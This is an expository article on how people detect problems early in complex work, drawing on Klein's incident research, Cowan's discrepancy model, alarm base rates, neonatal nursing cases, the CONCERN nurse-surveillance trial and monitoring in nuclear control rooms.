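# Problem detection in complex work: how people notice that something is wrong before it fails

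## What problem detection is and how it is studied

Problem detection is the point at which a person first becomes concerned that events may be taking an unexpected and undesirable direction that may call for action. This definition comes from *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004), a review of incidents from hospitals, warships, wildfires and other demanding workplaces. Detection comes before anyone has named the cause, and often before anyone can say what the problem is. Nurses, plant operators, pilots and editors do it as part of their ordinary work, and so do people who check what AI systems produce. Early detection leaves time to act, whereas a problem detected late may be impossible to recover from.

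A woman takes the milk out of her refrigerator and finds that the carton feels less cold than it should. Her slight unease is problem detection. She looks in the freezer compartment, finds the peas soft and concludes that the refrigerator is no longer holding its temperature. She has now identified the problem, because she can state it. When she finds a tear in the rubber seal of the door, she has diagnosed it. The steps are not always this separate, since seeing flames behind the refrigerator would take her through most of them at once. She may also never need the diagnosis if she only wants to save the food. Klein and his co-authors credit the distinction between detection and identification to G. F. Smith, who published *Defining Managerial Problems* in 1989.

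The distinction matters because people can succeed at one task and fail at the other. In a naval exercise that Klein and colleagues describe, the crew of a US cruiser expected a raid by about 40 aircraft. Six approached as a feint, and the commander took them for the leading flight of the main attack. His side intercepted all six about 200 miles out. More than 30 aircraft then came in from another bearing, too late for him to intercept them at a safe distance. The crew had no trouble noticing either group on the radar, but the commander misjudged what the small group meant. Problem detection in the harder sense concerns signs so faint that a competent person can see them and carry on as before.

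Detecting a problem does not commit people to fixing it. They may gather more information, watch more closely, tell a colleague, act at once or give up the original goal. They may also explain away what they noticed by interpreting it as harmless, so that they can keep their existing understanding of the situation.

Psychologists have studied how people deal with problems far more than how they notice them. In a typical laboratory study of problem solving, the experimenter hands the participant a problem, so the participant doesn't have to discover it. Management research had a similar gap. Berthon, Pitt and Morris (1998), in *The Impact of Individual and Organizational Factors on Problem Perception*, called the perception of problems possibly the least researched phase of decision making, and observed that most existing research was done in contrived settings and on one problem in isolation.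 Researchers also use several terms for roughly the same early moment, namely "problem recognition", "problem finding", "anomaly detection" and "crisis perception".

### From fault to symptom to sensor

People detect faults indirectly, through their symptoms. A fault is an event or condition, such as the torn seal, that threatens an intended outcome. It produces symptoms, which are disturbances that someone could notice, such as warmer milk or a motor that runs longer than usual. A symptom reaches a person only through a sensor, which may be the person's own hand or eye or an instrument such as a thermometer or fuel gauge. The reading becomes a cue when the person attends to it and takes it as a sign of something. Someone who doesn't know how long the motor normally runs may hear it running without recognizing that it has run too long.

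A problem can slip past at any link. The table follows the scheme that Klein and colleagues drew up from their incidents.

| Link | Property | How it can keep a problem from notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Several faults at once | People put every symptom down to the fault they found first |
| Fault | Potential fault | Nothing has failed yet; only the margin of safety has shrunk, as when the wind rises near a wildfire |
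| Symptom | Speed of change | Slow change offers no single moment that stands out |
| Symptom | Number and variety | Each symptom looks harmless alone |
| Symptom | Trajectory | Safe and unsafe courses look alike at the start |
| Symptom | Bifurcation point | An unstable state could still settle in several ways, and is easiest to recognize in hindsight |
| Symptom | Absence of an event | Only someone who expected the event can miss it |
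| Sensor | Completeness and placement | No sensor covers the place where the symptom appears |
| Sensor | Sensitivity | A probe that stops registering at 150°F cannot show a rise to 500°F |
| Sensor | Update rate | Readings arrive too seldom to reveal a trend |
| Sensor | Cost of use | Checking takes time or effort, or adds risk |
| Sensor | Credibility | People discount a sensor that they distrust |
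| Sensor | Turbulence of the background | Other signals are changing as well |

Problems develop at very different speeds. A road hazard can appear in less than a second, while trouble in some mines and dams has developed over many years. Slow change is harder to notice because each reading looks much like the one before it. Researchers use the term "going sour" for cases that deteriorate steadily while each symptom, on its own, seems too minor to signal a problem.

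A single reading doesn't show whether a situation is getting better or worse. A refrigerator at 7°C is fine if someone has just loaded it with warm shopping and the temperature is falling, but worrying if it was at 4°C last night and 5°C this morning. An observer needs at least two readings to see a direction and three to see whether the change is speeding up. In many of the incidents in the review, the important indicator was the rate of change or a shift in that rate. By the time anyone can tell a safe course from an unsafe one, however, it may be too late to correct it.

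An event that fails to happen leaves nothing to observe, so people notice its absence only if they were expecting it. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of a US cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile, though all of them should have been picking it up and warning the rest. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, kept his defenses up and turned his main attention elsewhere. There was no missile. The missing messages were evidence against a threat, but in other cases an absence is a sign of a problem, as when a safeguard fails to appear or promised resources do not arrive.

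Sensors also limit what people can detect. If a petrochemical plant has no temperature probe at a key point in the process, its operators will miss an early sign however alert they are. Slow updates cause a subtler problem, because they hide the trend even though each reading is accurate. The wildland firefighters in the review worried about how quickly they would hear of a weather change. A colleague or an automated system may also detect early signs without reporting them, so a problem that developed slowly looks like a sudden emergency to everyone else.

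Distrusting an instrument can hinder or help problem detection. People may ignore an unreliable gauge on the one occasion when it is right, but in one incident a nurse was right to doubt a test result. She was caring for a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky, which suggested low blood sugar to her. A quick test strip put the value between 45 and 90, where anything under 45 would have been critical. She repeated the test several times and still did not believe it. She wondered whether the strips were faulty or whether she had washed the blood off with water of the wrong temperature. Eventually she asked a laboratory worker who happened to be on the unit to draw blood, and the true value was 25. Before the laboratory result came back, an observer might have mistaken her suspicion for stubbornness, but it was based on knowing how such a test can fail and which babies are prone to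 low blood sugar.

Finally, readings in most workplaces fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, much as a refrigerator warms a little whenever someone opens the door. To detect a problem, people therefore usually have to distinguish the change that matters from many others. The normal fluctuations also make it easy to explain that change away as harmless.

### Cowan's model: discrepancies that add up

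Before the work of Klein's group, the most comprehensive account was a model of "problem recognition" that the management researcher D. A. Cowan published in 1986. The model centers on discrepancies between the situation a person observes and the one they want. In the first of its three stages, which Cowan called gestation or latency, discrepancies accumulate until they pass a threshold and the person notices them. In the second, categorization, the person classifies them as "a problem" or "not a problem".

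Suppose the owner of the refrigerator wants it at 4°C and becomes concerned once the daily excesses add up to more than 5 degrees. On Monday the reading is 5°C, an excess of 1. On Tuesday it is 6°C, which brings the total to 3. On Wednesday it is 7°C, which brings the total to 6, and she becomes concerned, although no single day's excess was more than 3 degrees. An owner with a threshold of 2 would have become concerned on Tuesday, and one with a threshold of 10 would not be concerned yet.

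In Cowan's model, two people who face the same gap may respond at different times. As Berthon and colleagues summarize it, recognition depends on the individual's way of thinking, on "task-role schemas" (the ready-made ideas that come with a job and its duties) and on the information situation. Cowan also held that a person's level of arousal affects their readiness to follow up an anomaly.

Cowan's account fits the common experience of shrugging off two oddities and acting on the third. But Cowan built it on earlier theoretical work and did not test it against data or derive it from actual cases of detection. Klein and colleagues also object that in difficult cases, the hard part is seeing a discrepancy at all.

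### Hits, misses and false alarms

People or machines that must decide whether to raise a concern can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report a fault, and a false alarm is a report when nothing is wrong. A correct decision is either a hit, which is a report of a real fault, or a correct rejection, which is silence when nothing is wrong. The hit rate is the share of *faulty* cases that draw a report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of *sound* cases that draw one. Neither rate gives the probability that a particular alarm is real, which is what a person who hears one most wants to know.

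That figure also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that have faults. For example, an alarm with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% might monitor 10,000 cases, 1% of which have faults.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15%. Five or six false alarms go off for every true one. In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

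*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When faults are rare, sound cases are so numerous that even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only to about 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase it to about 48%. If faults occurred in 10% of cases, the original alarm would be right two times in three.

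Lowering the threshold for concern does not solve this problem, because it flags more sound cases as well as more faults. If a lower threshold raised the hit rate to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 15%, only about 6% of alarms would be real.

People who work with such an alarm learn to discount it. They will usually be right to do so on any single occasion, but they will also tend to discount the alarms for the 90 real faults. Klein and colleagues argue that even a seemingly sensitive alerting system provides little information if it goes off too often, and that a high false-alarm rate makes it easier to dismiss the symptoms of a real problem. They regard graded alerts, which vary with the likelihood of trouble, as a promising alternative to alarms that are simply on or off. The same reasoning applies to warnings from people. If a junior nurse calls the doctor too readily, the doctor will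 take longer to come.

### The critical decision method

To fill in a table like the one above, a researcher must know the true state of every case, including the thousands that nobody worried about. Records of real work rarely include this information, so much of what researchers believe about expert problem detection comes from interviews, especially ones that use a technique called the critical decision method.

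Gary Klein developed the critical decision method in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, according to the page *Critical Decision Method* on his website. They were working on a project for the US Army Research Institute about fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. The method extends the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan described in 1954. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) lists among the method's components memory tasks and protocol analysis, the close study of what people report about their own thinking.

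The interviewer begins by asking an experienced person for a brief account of one hard, non-routine incident. The two then go back over it and build a timeline. *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the parent technique, in which the timeline covers both physical events, such as an alarm going off, and what the person perceived and thought at the time. Next, the interviewer picks out the key judgments and establishes what information the person had when making each one. The interviewer asks hypothetical questions last. For example, an interviewer might ask the owner of the refrigerator whether she would have noticed anything if she had been pouring the milk for someone else in a hurry. Throughout, the interviewer asks what information the person recalls using and avoids asking *why* the person reached a judgment.

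The method suits problem detection because its accounts of incidents include how the problem was discovered. Klein and colleagues could draw on more than 1,000 such incidents, including some from interviews with 19 nurses in neonatal intensive care, 37 weather forecasters and 26 fireground commanders. They added five interviews with wildland firefighters and three with surgeons. An earlier conference paper by Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) drew on 52 incidents selected because they involved problem detection.

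Klein's group itself insists that these accounts yield hypotheses, not measurements. Memory can distort an incident, and because the teller knows how it ended, they can easily mistake a detail that seemed trivial at the time for the clue that revealed the problem. Describing a perception as a list of cues also tends to oversimplify it. Interviewers follow up each answer as they see fit, so no two respondents face the same questions. For this review, the researchers neither coded the incidents nor counted how often each pattern occurred.

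Selection is a further difficulty, and perhaps the most serious one for judging how good experts are. Incidents enter the collection because someone remembered them. The nurse who was right to distrust a test strip remembered it, but a nurse who distrusted one and learned from the laboratory that the baby was fine probably soon forgot. Interviews of this kind can show that experts sometimes catch a problem from very slight signs, and can suggest how, but they cannot provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate because undiscovered misses and unfounded worries are mostly absent. An experimenter who plants known faults can count both misses and false alarms, but participants who have come to look for faults already suspect that there are some to find.

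## The infant with sepsis: how an experienced nurse saw what a trainee missed

Near the end of a shift in a neonatal intensive care unit, an experienced nurse walked past an incubator and the baby inside caught her eye. She was instructing a trainee who had almost finished orientation and was giving this baby most of his care. The baby's color was off, his skin was mottled and his belly looked slightly rounded. The instructor stopped to read the chart, which showed an unstable temperature. She also saw that his heel was still bleeding several minutes after someone had pricked it to draw blood. When she asked how the baby was doing, the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy.

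The instructor immediately fetched the doctor and told him they were "in big trouble" with this baby. She listed the temperature, the color, the lethargy and the bleeding. He put the baby on antibiotics and ordered cultures, which are laboratory tests for bacteria. The baby was developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

When the two nurses talked later, the instructor learned that the trainee had known the infant's temperature was dropping. It had fallen at each of four readings, and the trainee had responded by turning up the incubator's heat. The instructor could not tell whether the trainee had missed the other signs or had seen them without connecting them.

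Klein and colleagues open their account of problem detection with this incident because both nurses had the same signs in front of them. They think the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin. In a sense she had detected a problem, because she thought the baby was getting cold. That would make a low temperature a reason to add heat, but it would have nothing to do with a bleeding heel. The instructor thought the baby was getting sick, so she saw the temperature, the skin, the sleepiness and the heel as signs of the same problem.

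The trainee's mistake also shows why the group disagreed with Cowan, whose model starts from the gap between what a person observes and what they want. She was attending to that kind of gap, because she wanted the baby to be warmer. Klein and his co-authors think the gap between what a person observes and what they expect matters more. If the baby had merely been cold, the extra heat should have warmed him, so any further drop in his temperature after she turned up the heat was evidence against her explanation. But only someone who expected him to warm up would have found the drop surprising.

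### Doubting a frame

The group treats problem detection as a form of sensemaking, which means fitting events into a story that explains them. They use what they call the data/frame model, in which a frame is the story, script or schema by which a person currently understands a situation. People build a frame from the data they have and, at the same time, use it to decide what to look for next and what counts as data.

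People can do several things with a frame. A nurse who believes that a baby is cold elaborates the frame when she checks whether somebody left the incubator open. She preserves it when she attributes his sleepiness to a recent feed. She may compare it with a rival frame, such as infection, and she reframes if she decides that he is sick rather than cold. She can also begin to question whether "cold" is the right explanation. Klein and colleagues consider that first doubt central to problem detection. She can have it before she has a better explanation, although they argue that having one available helps a great deal.

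They describe three reasons a person might start to doubt. The clearest is a direct contradiction, which they call a "framebreaker". The main raid in the naval exercise was a framebreaker because its appearance showed the commander that the first six aircraft had been a feint.

Doubt may also come from small discrepancies that accumulate, as Cowan proposed. In his model, doubt builds more or less steadily towards the threshold. Klein and his co-authors accept that discrepancies may add up to doubt, but they suspect that someone who has let several pass has been explaining them away, and that each explanation commits the person further to the frame. Doubt would then stay low, or even fall, until the person suddenly abandons the frame.

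The remaining ground for doubt is a subtle cue whose significance the person grasps, like the baby's mottled skin. Most of the group's incidents involve such a cue, including the missile report in the Gulf War. The cruiser's commander noticed the other ships' silence only because he expected them to report the missile. Unlike the instructor, he questioned an alarming frame rather than a reassuring one. He also kept his defenses up to reduce the harm if he was wrong.

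The nurse who distrusted a normal blood-sugar test is harder to fit into this scheme. Her frame was that the baby had low blood sugar, and when the test strip contradicted it, she explained the strip away. Klein and his co-authors use that phrase for what she did, but they also say that people cling to mistaken frames by explaining evidence away. Since she and a stubborn colleague would be described in the same terms under the model, we can't use it to tell in advance which of them to believe. It counts in her favor that she knew how such a strip could mislead and that she sought a test that could have proved her wrong.

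### Expertise, stance and attention

Klein and colleagues single out three influences on whether a person will notice a subtle cue: expertise, stance and the management of attention.

In most of the incidents, the skill lay in seeing that several signs went together, though expertise also includes sharper perception. In another neonatal case, a nurse was caring each night for a very premature boy, of 25 or 26 weeks, whom nobody really expected to live. When he was two or three days old, she noticed fine tremors in his limbs on one side and told the charge nurse that she thought he was having seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and his oxygen level fell with each one. He was also thrusting his tongue, so mildly that it looked like sucking. Babies of 25 weeks do not normally have a suck reflex, though most people would find it reassuring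 to see a newborn suck. On the third night she convinced one of the physicians. Tests showed a grade 4 brain bleed, the most severe grade in premature babies. Medication resolved the seizures, and he eventually went home with no damage.

To see that the movement was odd, this nurse had to know what was typical for that age, because the same movement would have been normal in an older baby. Experienced people also have better mental models, which are working ideas of how a process or an instrument behaves. Klein's group contrasts a skilled operator, who knows when and why an instrument misleads, with a novice who believes every reading, runs into trouble and then decides never to trust the instrument again. But experts may also be more prone than novices to explain away inconvenient data, because they can think of more explanations.

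Stance is a person's orientation to the situation. It can range from denial that anything could go wrong to hysteria over every minor sign, with a confident "can-do" attitude and an alert expectation of trouble in between. The instructor had seen enough babies deteriorate that she was searching for the next one, while the trainee was monitoring and recording as her job required. Skilled weather forecasters also come to work looking for "the problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that they will need to watch, whereas less skilled forecasters often just try to make the best estimate.

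The group reports that in half of the neonatal incidents, the nurse was already vigilant, which helped her see what early cues meant. Without a comparison figure, this does not show that stance matters. If nurses are vigilant just as often when they miss a sick baby, or on ordinary shifts, vigilance did not make the difference.

A person's own unease may also serve as a cue. Klein and his co-authors cite an experiment by Antoine Bechara and others, published in 1997, in which healthy participants showed bodily signs of anxiety at risky choices before they were aware of the risk. Participants whose brain damage had removed this reaction were much worse at detecting the risk and responding to it. Klein and his co-authors add that someone who is already anxious might have difficulty, presumably because a little more anxiety is hard to notice.

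Expertise and stance affect problem detection largely through attention, because they determine what a person monitors, scans for or ignores. People can fail to see something in plain view if they don't expect it or if it has no bearing on their task. Some of the people interviewed decided in advance how long a lack of progress could go on before it counted as a problem, so they did not have to rely on noticing it. A wildland firefighter described setting an "egg timer" in his mind when conditions were not improving as fast as he expected. He would give them a little longer and withdraw if they kept getting worse. A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions decided to switch to open surgery if the team had not positively identified a particular duct within another five minutes.

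### Which comes first, the cue or the doubt?

Klein and colleagues admit that this account is circular. Some signs of trouble are clear only to someone who is already worried, yet those signs are supposed to be the reason for the worry. The mottled skin made the instructor think of sepsis, but she saw it as a warning because she already had sepsis in mind. Klein and colleagues connect this to a puzzle that the philosopher Harald Høffding raised in 1889. To recognize a thing, it seems, one must already know what it is, which means having recognized it.

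They answer that in subtle cases, noticing the cue and reframing the situation may be the same act. The instructor realized that the baby might be in trouble as she saw that the color was off, without first considering what the color might mean and then deciding to investigate. She could do this because she had an alternative explanation, sepsis, ready in her mind. The group's diagram puts questioning the frame and reframing in separate boxes with arrows between them, but they warn that this separation may misrepresent how people think.

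If they are right, people usually miss a subtle problem because they fail to rethink the situation, even though their senses are working well. Telling the trainee to look harder at the baby's skin would then have done little good. She needed to know how sepsis looks in a newborn so that she could consider another explanation for what she saw.

A less radical possibility is that a faint impression prompts a faint doubt, which makes the person look again and find a clearer sign, and that this repeats until the person is sure. The instructor's story fits this answer at least as well. She glanced, stopped, read the chart, noticed the heel and questioned the trainee before she called the doctor. This answer avoids the vicious circle, because the first step requires only that something looks slightly wrong. It also keeps cue and doubt distinct, so a researcher could in principle study them separately.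 Interviews are unlikely to decide between the two answers, since nobody can reliably report the order of events within a single glance.

### Do the incidents refute Cowan?

Klein and colleagues conclude that none of their cases fit a framework of accumulating discrepancies, but the way they chose the cases weakens their evidence against it. They selected mainly incidents with subtle cues from their interviews because they thought these posed the greatest challenge. Such a selection will include few people who dismissed two obvious oddities and acted on the third, however common such people are. The incidents can show that Cowan's model leaves something out, but not how often it is right.

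Memory has the same effect, because people can remember and describe a single revealing glance more easily than a worry that grew over several hours. Because the incidents were not coded, a second reader also has no record to use in checking whether each case really failed to fit.

A modest change to Cowan's model would let it handle the sepsis case. Suppose that each discrepancy has a size *d* and that each person gives it a weight *w*, so that concern begins when

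*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … > *T*,

where *T* is the person's threshold. Let the threshold be 5 for both nurses, and let the skin, the temperature, the bleeding and the sleepiness each count as a discrepancy of size 1. If the trainee gives each sign a weight of 1, her total is 4 and she never becomes concerned. If the instructor gives mottled skin a weight of 6, she becomes concerned at the first glance, exactly as she described.

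However, the repaired explanation depends entirely on the weights, and Cowan's model does not explain how an experienced nurse acquires hers. The weights also cannot be fixed. Falling temperatures meant little to the trainee but a great deal to the instructor once she had seen the infant's skin, so the weight of one sign has to depend on which others are present. Weights that change with the overall pattern are similar to a frame. The two sides therefore disagree less than their wording suggests, and Klein's group better explains why some cases are difficult.

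The case of the premature baby's tremors may involve both processes. The nurse suspected seizures on the first night, but the doctors dismissed the tremors. One of them agreed to tests only after two more nights of stronger and more varied signs, which looks very much like discrepancies adding up to a threshold. The group lists accumulation among the grounds for doubt and concedes that some incidents with several anomalies are consistent with Cowan's account.

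One prediction by Klein and his co-authors could distinguish their account from Cowan's. Suppose a person with a threshold of 5 sees three minor anomalies worth 1 each, then strong contrary evidence worth 4. In Cowan's model, the total reaches 7 and the person becomes concerned, while someone who sees only the strong evidence stays at 4 and does not. Klein and his co-authors predict instead that a person who has already explained away the minor anomalies will be *less* moved by the strong evidence than someone who never saw them. An experimenter could show the minor anomalies to a random half of the participants and compare how the two groups respond to the strong evidence. Klein and his co-authors proposed this as future research in 2005 and had no results to report.

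### When a nurse's hunch deserves trust

Knowing how experts detect problems does not establish how often they are right. Gary Klein took up that question with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing that confident intuitions are often wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree but mostly did not. They adopt Herbert Simon's definition, that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory. By this definition, a nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing the same kind of thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired.

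Two conditions follow. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Neonatal nurses are among the paper's chief examples of people who meet both conditions. A baby who is about to become visibly ill very probably shows early signs, and a neonatal nurse sees many sick babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

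The nursing research gives some independent support for this. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, who collected the sepsis incident, studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did this. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training guide to the early signs of sepsis. This is better evidence than an anecdote because it suggests that the cues were not just one nurse's belief, but it doesn't show how often a nurse who sees those cues is mistaken.

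The nurse can't judge a hunch by how certain it feels, either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as confident in his insight about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell a skilled intuition from a baseless one by how it feels, and they advise judging a hunch by the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

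That advice applies to individual tasks, not to whole professions. In a 1992 review of expertise in different occupations, James Shanteau listed nurses both among the professions whose experienced members perform well and among those whose experienced members perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. The blood-sugar nurse was well placed to learn because a laboratory test could show her the true value. Someone who raises an early alarm about a patient often gets less clear feedback. If the doctor treats the patient and the patient recovers, it may never be clear whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

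In the worst environments, people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician with a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself.

A statistical formula tends to do better than a person when cues are real but weak. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat clinicians in 63 studies, tied with them in 65 and lost in 8. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since a person shown the same case twice may give two different answers. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians weighed the scores on a personality test. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A computer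 might therefore be able to extract a useful warning from nurses' behavior, even if individual nurses are inconsistent.

### The CONCERN trial

A team led by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University built such a system for adult hospital wards. They called it CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). It is based on the premise that nurses who worry about a patient check on them more often and at odd hours.

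According to the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), the system counts it as increased surveillance when a nurse takes vital signs every two hours on a ward whose policy requires them every six. It also counts some treatment decisions, such as holding back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 when it is usually around 90. Every hour, the software processes the last 24 hours of each patient's electronic record and produces a green, yellow or red score. The developers trained it to predict deterioration within the next 24 hours, defined as death, cardiac arrest, sepsis or an unplanned move to intensive care. Nurses and prescribing clinicians see the color in the patient list when they log in, and can click on it to see which factors produced it.

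An earlier description of the project, *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, explains why the project shows the score to everyone. Nurses record their concerns throughout the electronic record, but other staff rarely read them. With a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a colored sheet at the front, but electronic records had nothing as noticeable. The nurse who suspected seizures had the same difficulty. She charted the tremors on the first night but didn't persuade a doctor until the third.

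The trial ran for a year in 74 units across two health systems. It was cluster-randomized, meaning that the researchers randomly assigned whole units, rather than individual patients, to have the score or go without it. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions reports 33,024 hospital stays in the group with the score and 27,869 under usual care. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Patients also went home more than half a day sooner on average, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

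Few patients in either group died, so the absolute difference is small. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Across the 33,024 stays, that is roughly 130 fewer deaths than expected at the usual-care rate, before any adjustment for differences between the groups.

Some of the publicity claims more than these numbers support. Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, quotes one of the developers as saying that 12% more people left the hospital alive. The share of survivors cannot have risen by 12%, because about 99% of patients survived under usual care too. The figure may refer to how quickly patients went home. Casey also reports that CONCERN predicts deterioration "up to" 42 hours earlier than typical methods. That is a maximum, but the Columbia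 announcement gives it as "nearly two days earlier" without saying so.

The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), listed unplanned transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce, but in the trial the risk of such a transfer rose by 24.9%. Casey presents the increase as a sign that staff were responding in time. The fall in deaths makes this plausible, because a doctor who takes a warning seriously may well move the patient sooner. But this interpretation came after the result, and some of the extra transfers may have been unnecessary. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who admires the study, also leaves open whether patients rescued that early would have needed rescuing.

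The researchers also changed their analysis because so many patients moved between units during their stay. They had planned to compare units over time, including the six months before the system arrived, but analyzed individual patients instead. Rossetti reports the change, and the original plan had already included analyses of individual patients. Movement between units would more likely hide a benefit than create one, since some patients will have spent time on wards with and without the system.

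The trial is the best evidence so far that nurses' concern contains information that the rest of the hospital was failing to use. But the researchers compared wards that had the whole package, including the display and the staff training, with wards that had none of it. They did not compare the package with a similar colored score computed from vital signs alone, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' worry. Gleason also points out that the worry behind an extra set of readings may start with someone other than the nurse, such as a care technician, a medical student or a relative who rushes out to find help. Nurses also chart differently, and on a hectic shift a nurse may enter readings long after taking them.

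An earlier study, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), tested a computer alert on general medical wards. The alert was good at identifying patients in danger. Of those who triggered it, 10.4% died, against 1.2% of the others. But notifying a nurse changed neither the number of transfers to intensive care nor the number of deaths. Perhaps the nurses already knew which of their patients were in trouble. CONCERN, by contrast, sends information from the nurses to the whole team. That may explain the different results, although the two systems differ in too many other ways to prove it. The explanation fits the case of the premature baby, whose nurse detected the problem two nights before she could get anyone to act on it.

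A system of this kind also depends on someone on the ward being worried. If CONCERN had been running on the neonatal unit, the instructor's extra look at the chart and her call to the doctor might eventually have raised the baby's score. The trainee was taking the temperature at the usual times and correcting it with the incubator's heater, so her records would have shown four falling readings but little sign that anyone was concerned.

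## Nuclear control rooms: noticing a change when the readings always change

The operators of a nuclear power plant cannot look inside the reactor the way a nurse can look at a baby's skin, so they depend on a room full of gauges, charts, lamps and screens. Even on an ordinary day, some instruments are faulty and many readings are changing for harmless reasons.

Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed what operators actually do in working control rooms, and published their results in 2000 as *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*. A common assumption had been that monitoring a nuclear plant in normal operation is a vigilance task, in which a person waits through a long quiet period for a rare signal.

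Researchers studied control rooms at two Canadian plants, one almost entirely analog and the other slightly more computerized, according to Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design*. *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, another paper on the fieldwork, reports that they observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours in all. The researchers concluded that monitoring was closer to problem solving than to a vigilance task. Operators had to pick out and follow up the few changes that mattered while many other things were changing.

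### Why a plant is never quiet

A large plant has so many components that some are always broken, out of adjustment or taken apart for repair. If a plant had 10,000 components and each was out of service for only one day a year, about 27 would be out of service on an average day. These outages need not be dangerous, because plants have backup systems, but each can produce odd readings and alarms.

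An operator therefore can't judge a reading without knowing the state of the equipment behind it. Zero flow through a pump is a serious sign if the pump should be running, but if technicians took the pump apart that morning, the operator expects zero and would worry about any other reading.

In *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008) report on about 24 hours they spent with five crews at a 1,350-megawatt plant in Brazil during a planned shutdown and start-up. Technicians began testing instruments soon after the reactor shut down. The alarm system did not account for the shutdown, so the tests set off one alarm after another. The plant's automatic controls used the same signals, so they began blocking equipment unnecessarily, including the system that removes heat from the reactor. One operator complained that the crew couldn't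 tell whether a stoppage came from the tests or from a real problem.

### How operators finish the design

Operators in both Canadian plants had changed their control rooms to make monitoring easier. They made important information stand out, removed meaningless changes and created information that the designers had not provided. Roth calls this "finishing the design".

Operators can make a signal stand out by moving an alarm limit. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) describes fieldwork in which Vicente and his colleagues saw operators tighten a limit or create an extra early alarm when they suspected that a reading was drifting. Suppose a tank is normally 60% full and its alarm goes off at 20%. If the tank loses one percentage point an hour, the alarm will sound after 40 hours. An operator who suspects a leak can reset the alarm to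 55% and hear it after five. The firefighter with the "egg timer" in his mind also decided in advance what would count as trouble, but he had to remember to check. Resetting alarms is extra work, however, and Herdt and colleagues cite research in which operators who could change the limits sometimes missed more events.

Operators also reduce noise. The Brazilian supervisor wanted to silence the alarms during the tests, but he could only do so by working inside a rack of automation equipment, which was against the rules. Carvalho and colleagues think that silencing them would clearly have helped, since the reactor was already shut down. The supervisor instead stopped the tests that were causing the alarms after two hours. He later let the tests restart, then stopped them again an hour after that.

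Some strategies help operators remember what to watch. Many readings in an older control room appear on strip-chart recorders, in which a pen draws a line on moving paper behind a small door. Operators in the Canadian study left a recorder's door open when its reading needed closer watching than usual. The open door stands out in a row of closed ones and reminds colleagues as well as the person who opened it.

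Operators check one indicator against another because any single instrument may mislead them. During the start-up in Brazil, a worker walking around the plant noticed a leak in an auxiliary tank and telephoned the control room. If the level fell too far, the reactor could shut down automatically. The control room had no alarm for that tank, and its only indication of the level was a strip chart on a side panel. The operator who took the call told the supervisor that the water was going down and had someone look at the chart. Without the worker's report, the crew would have had little reason to check it.

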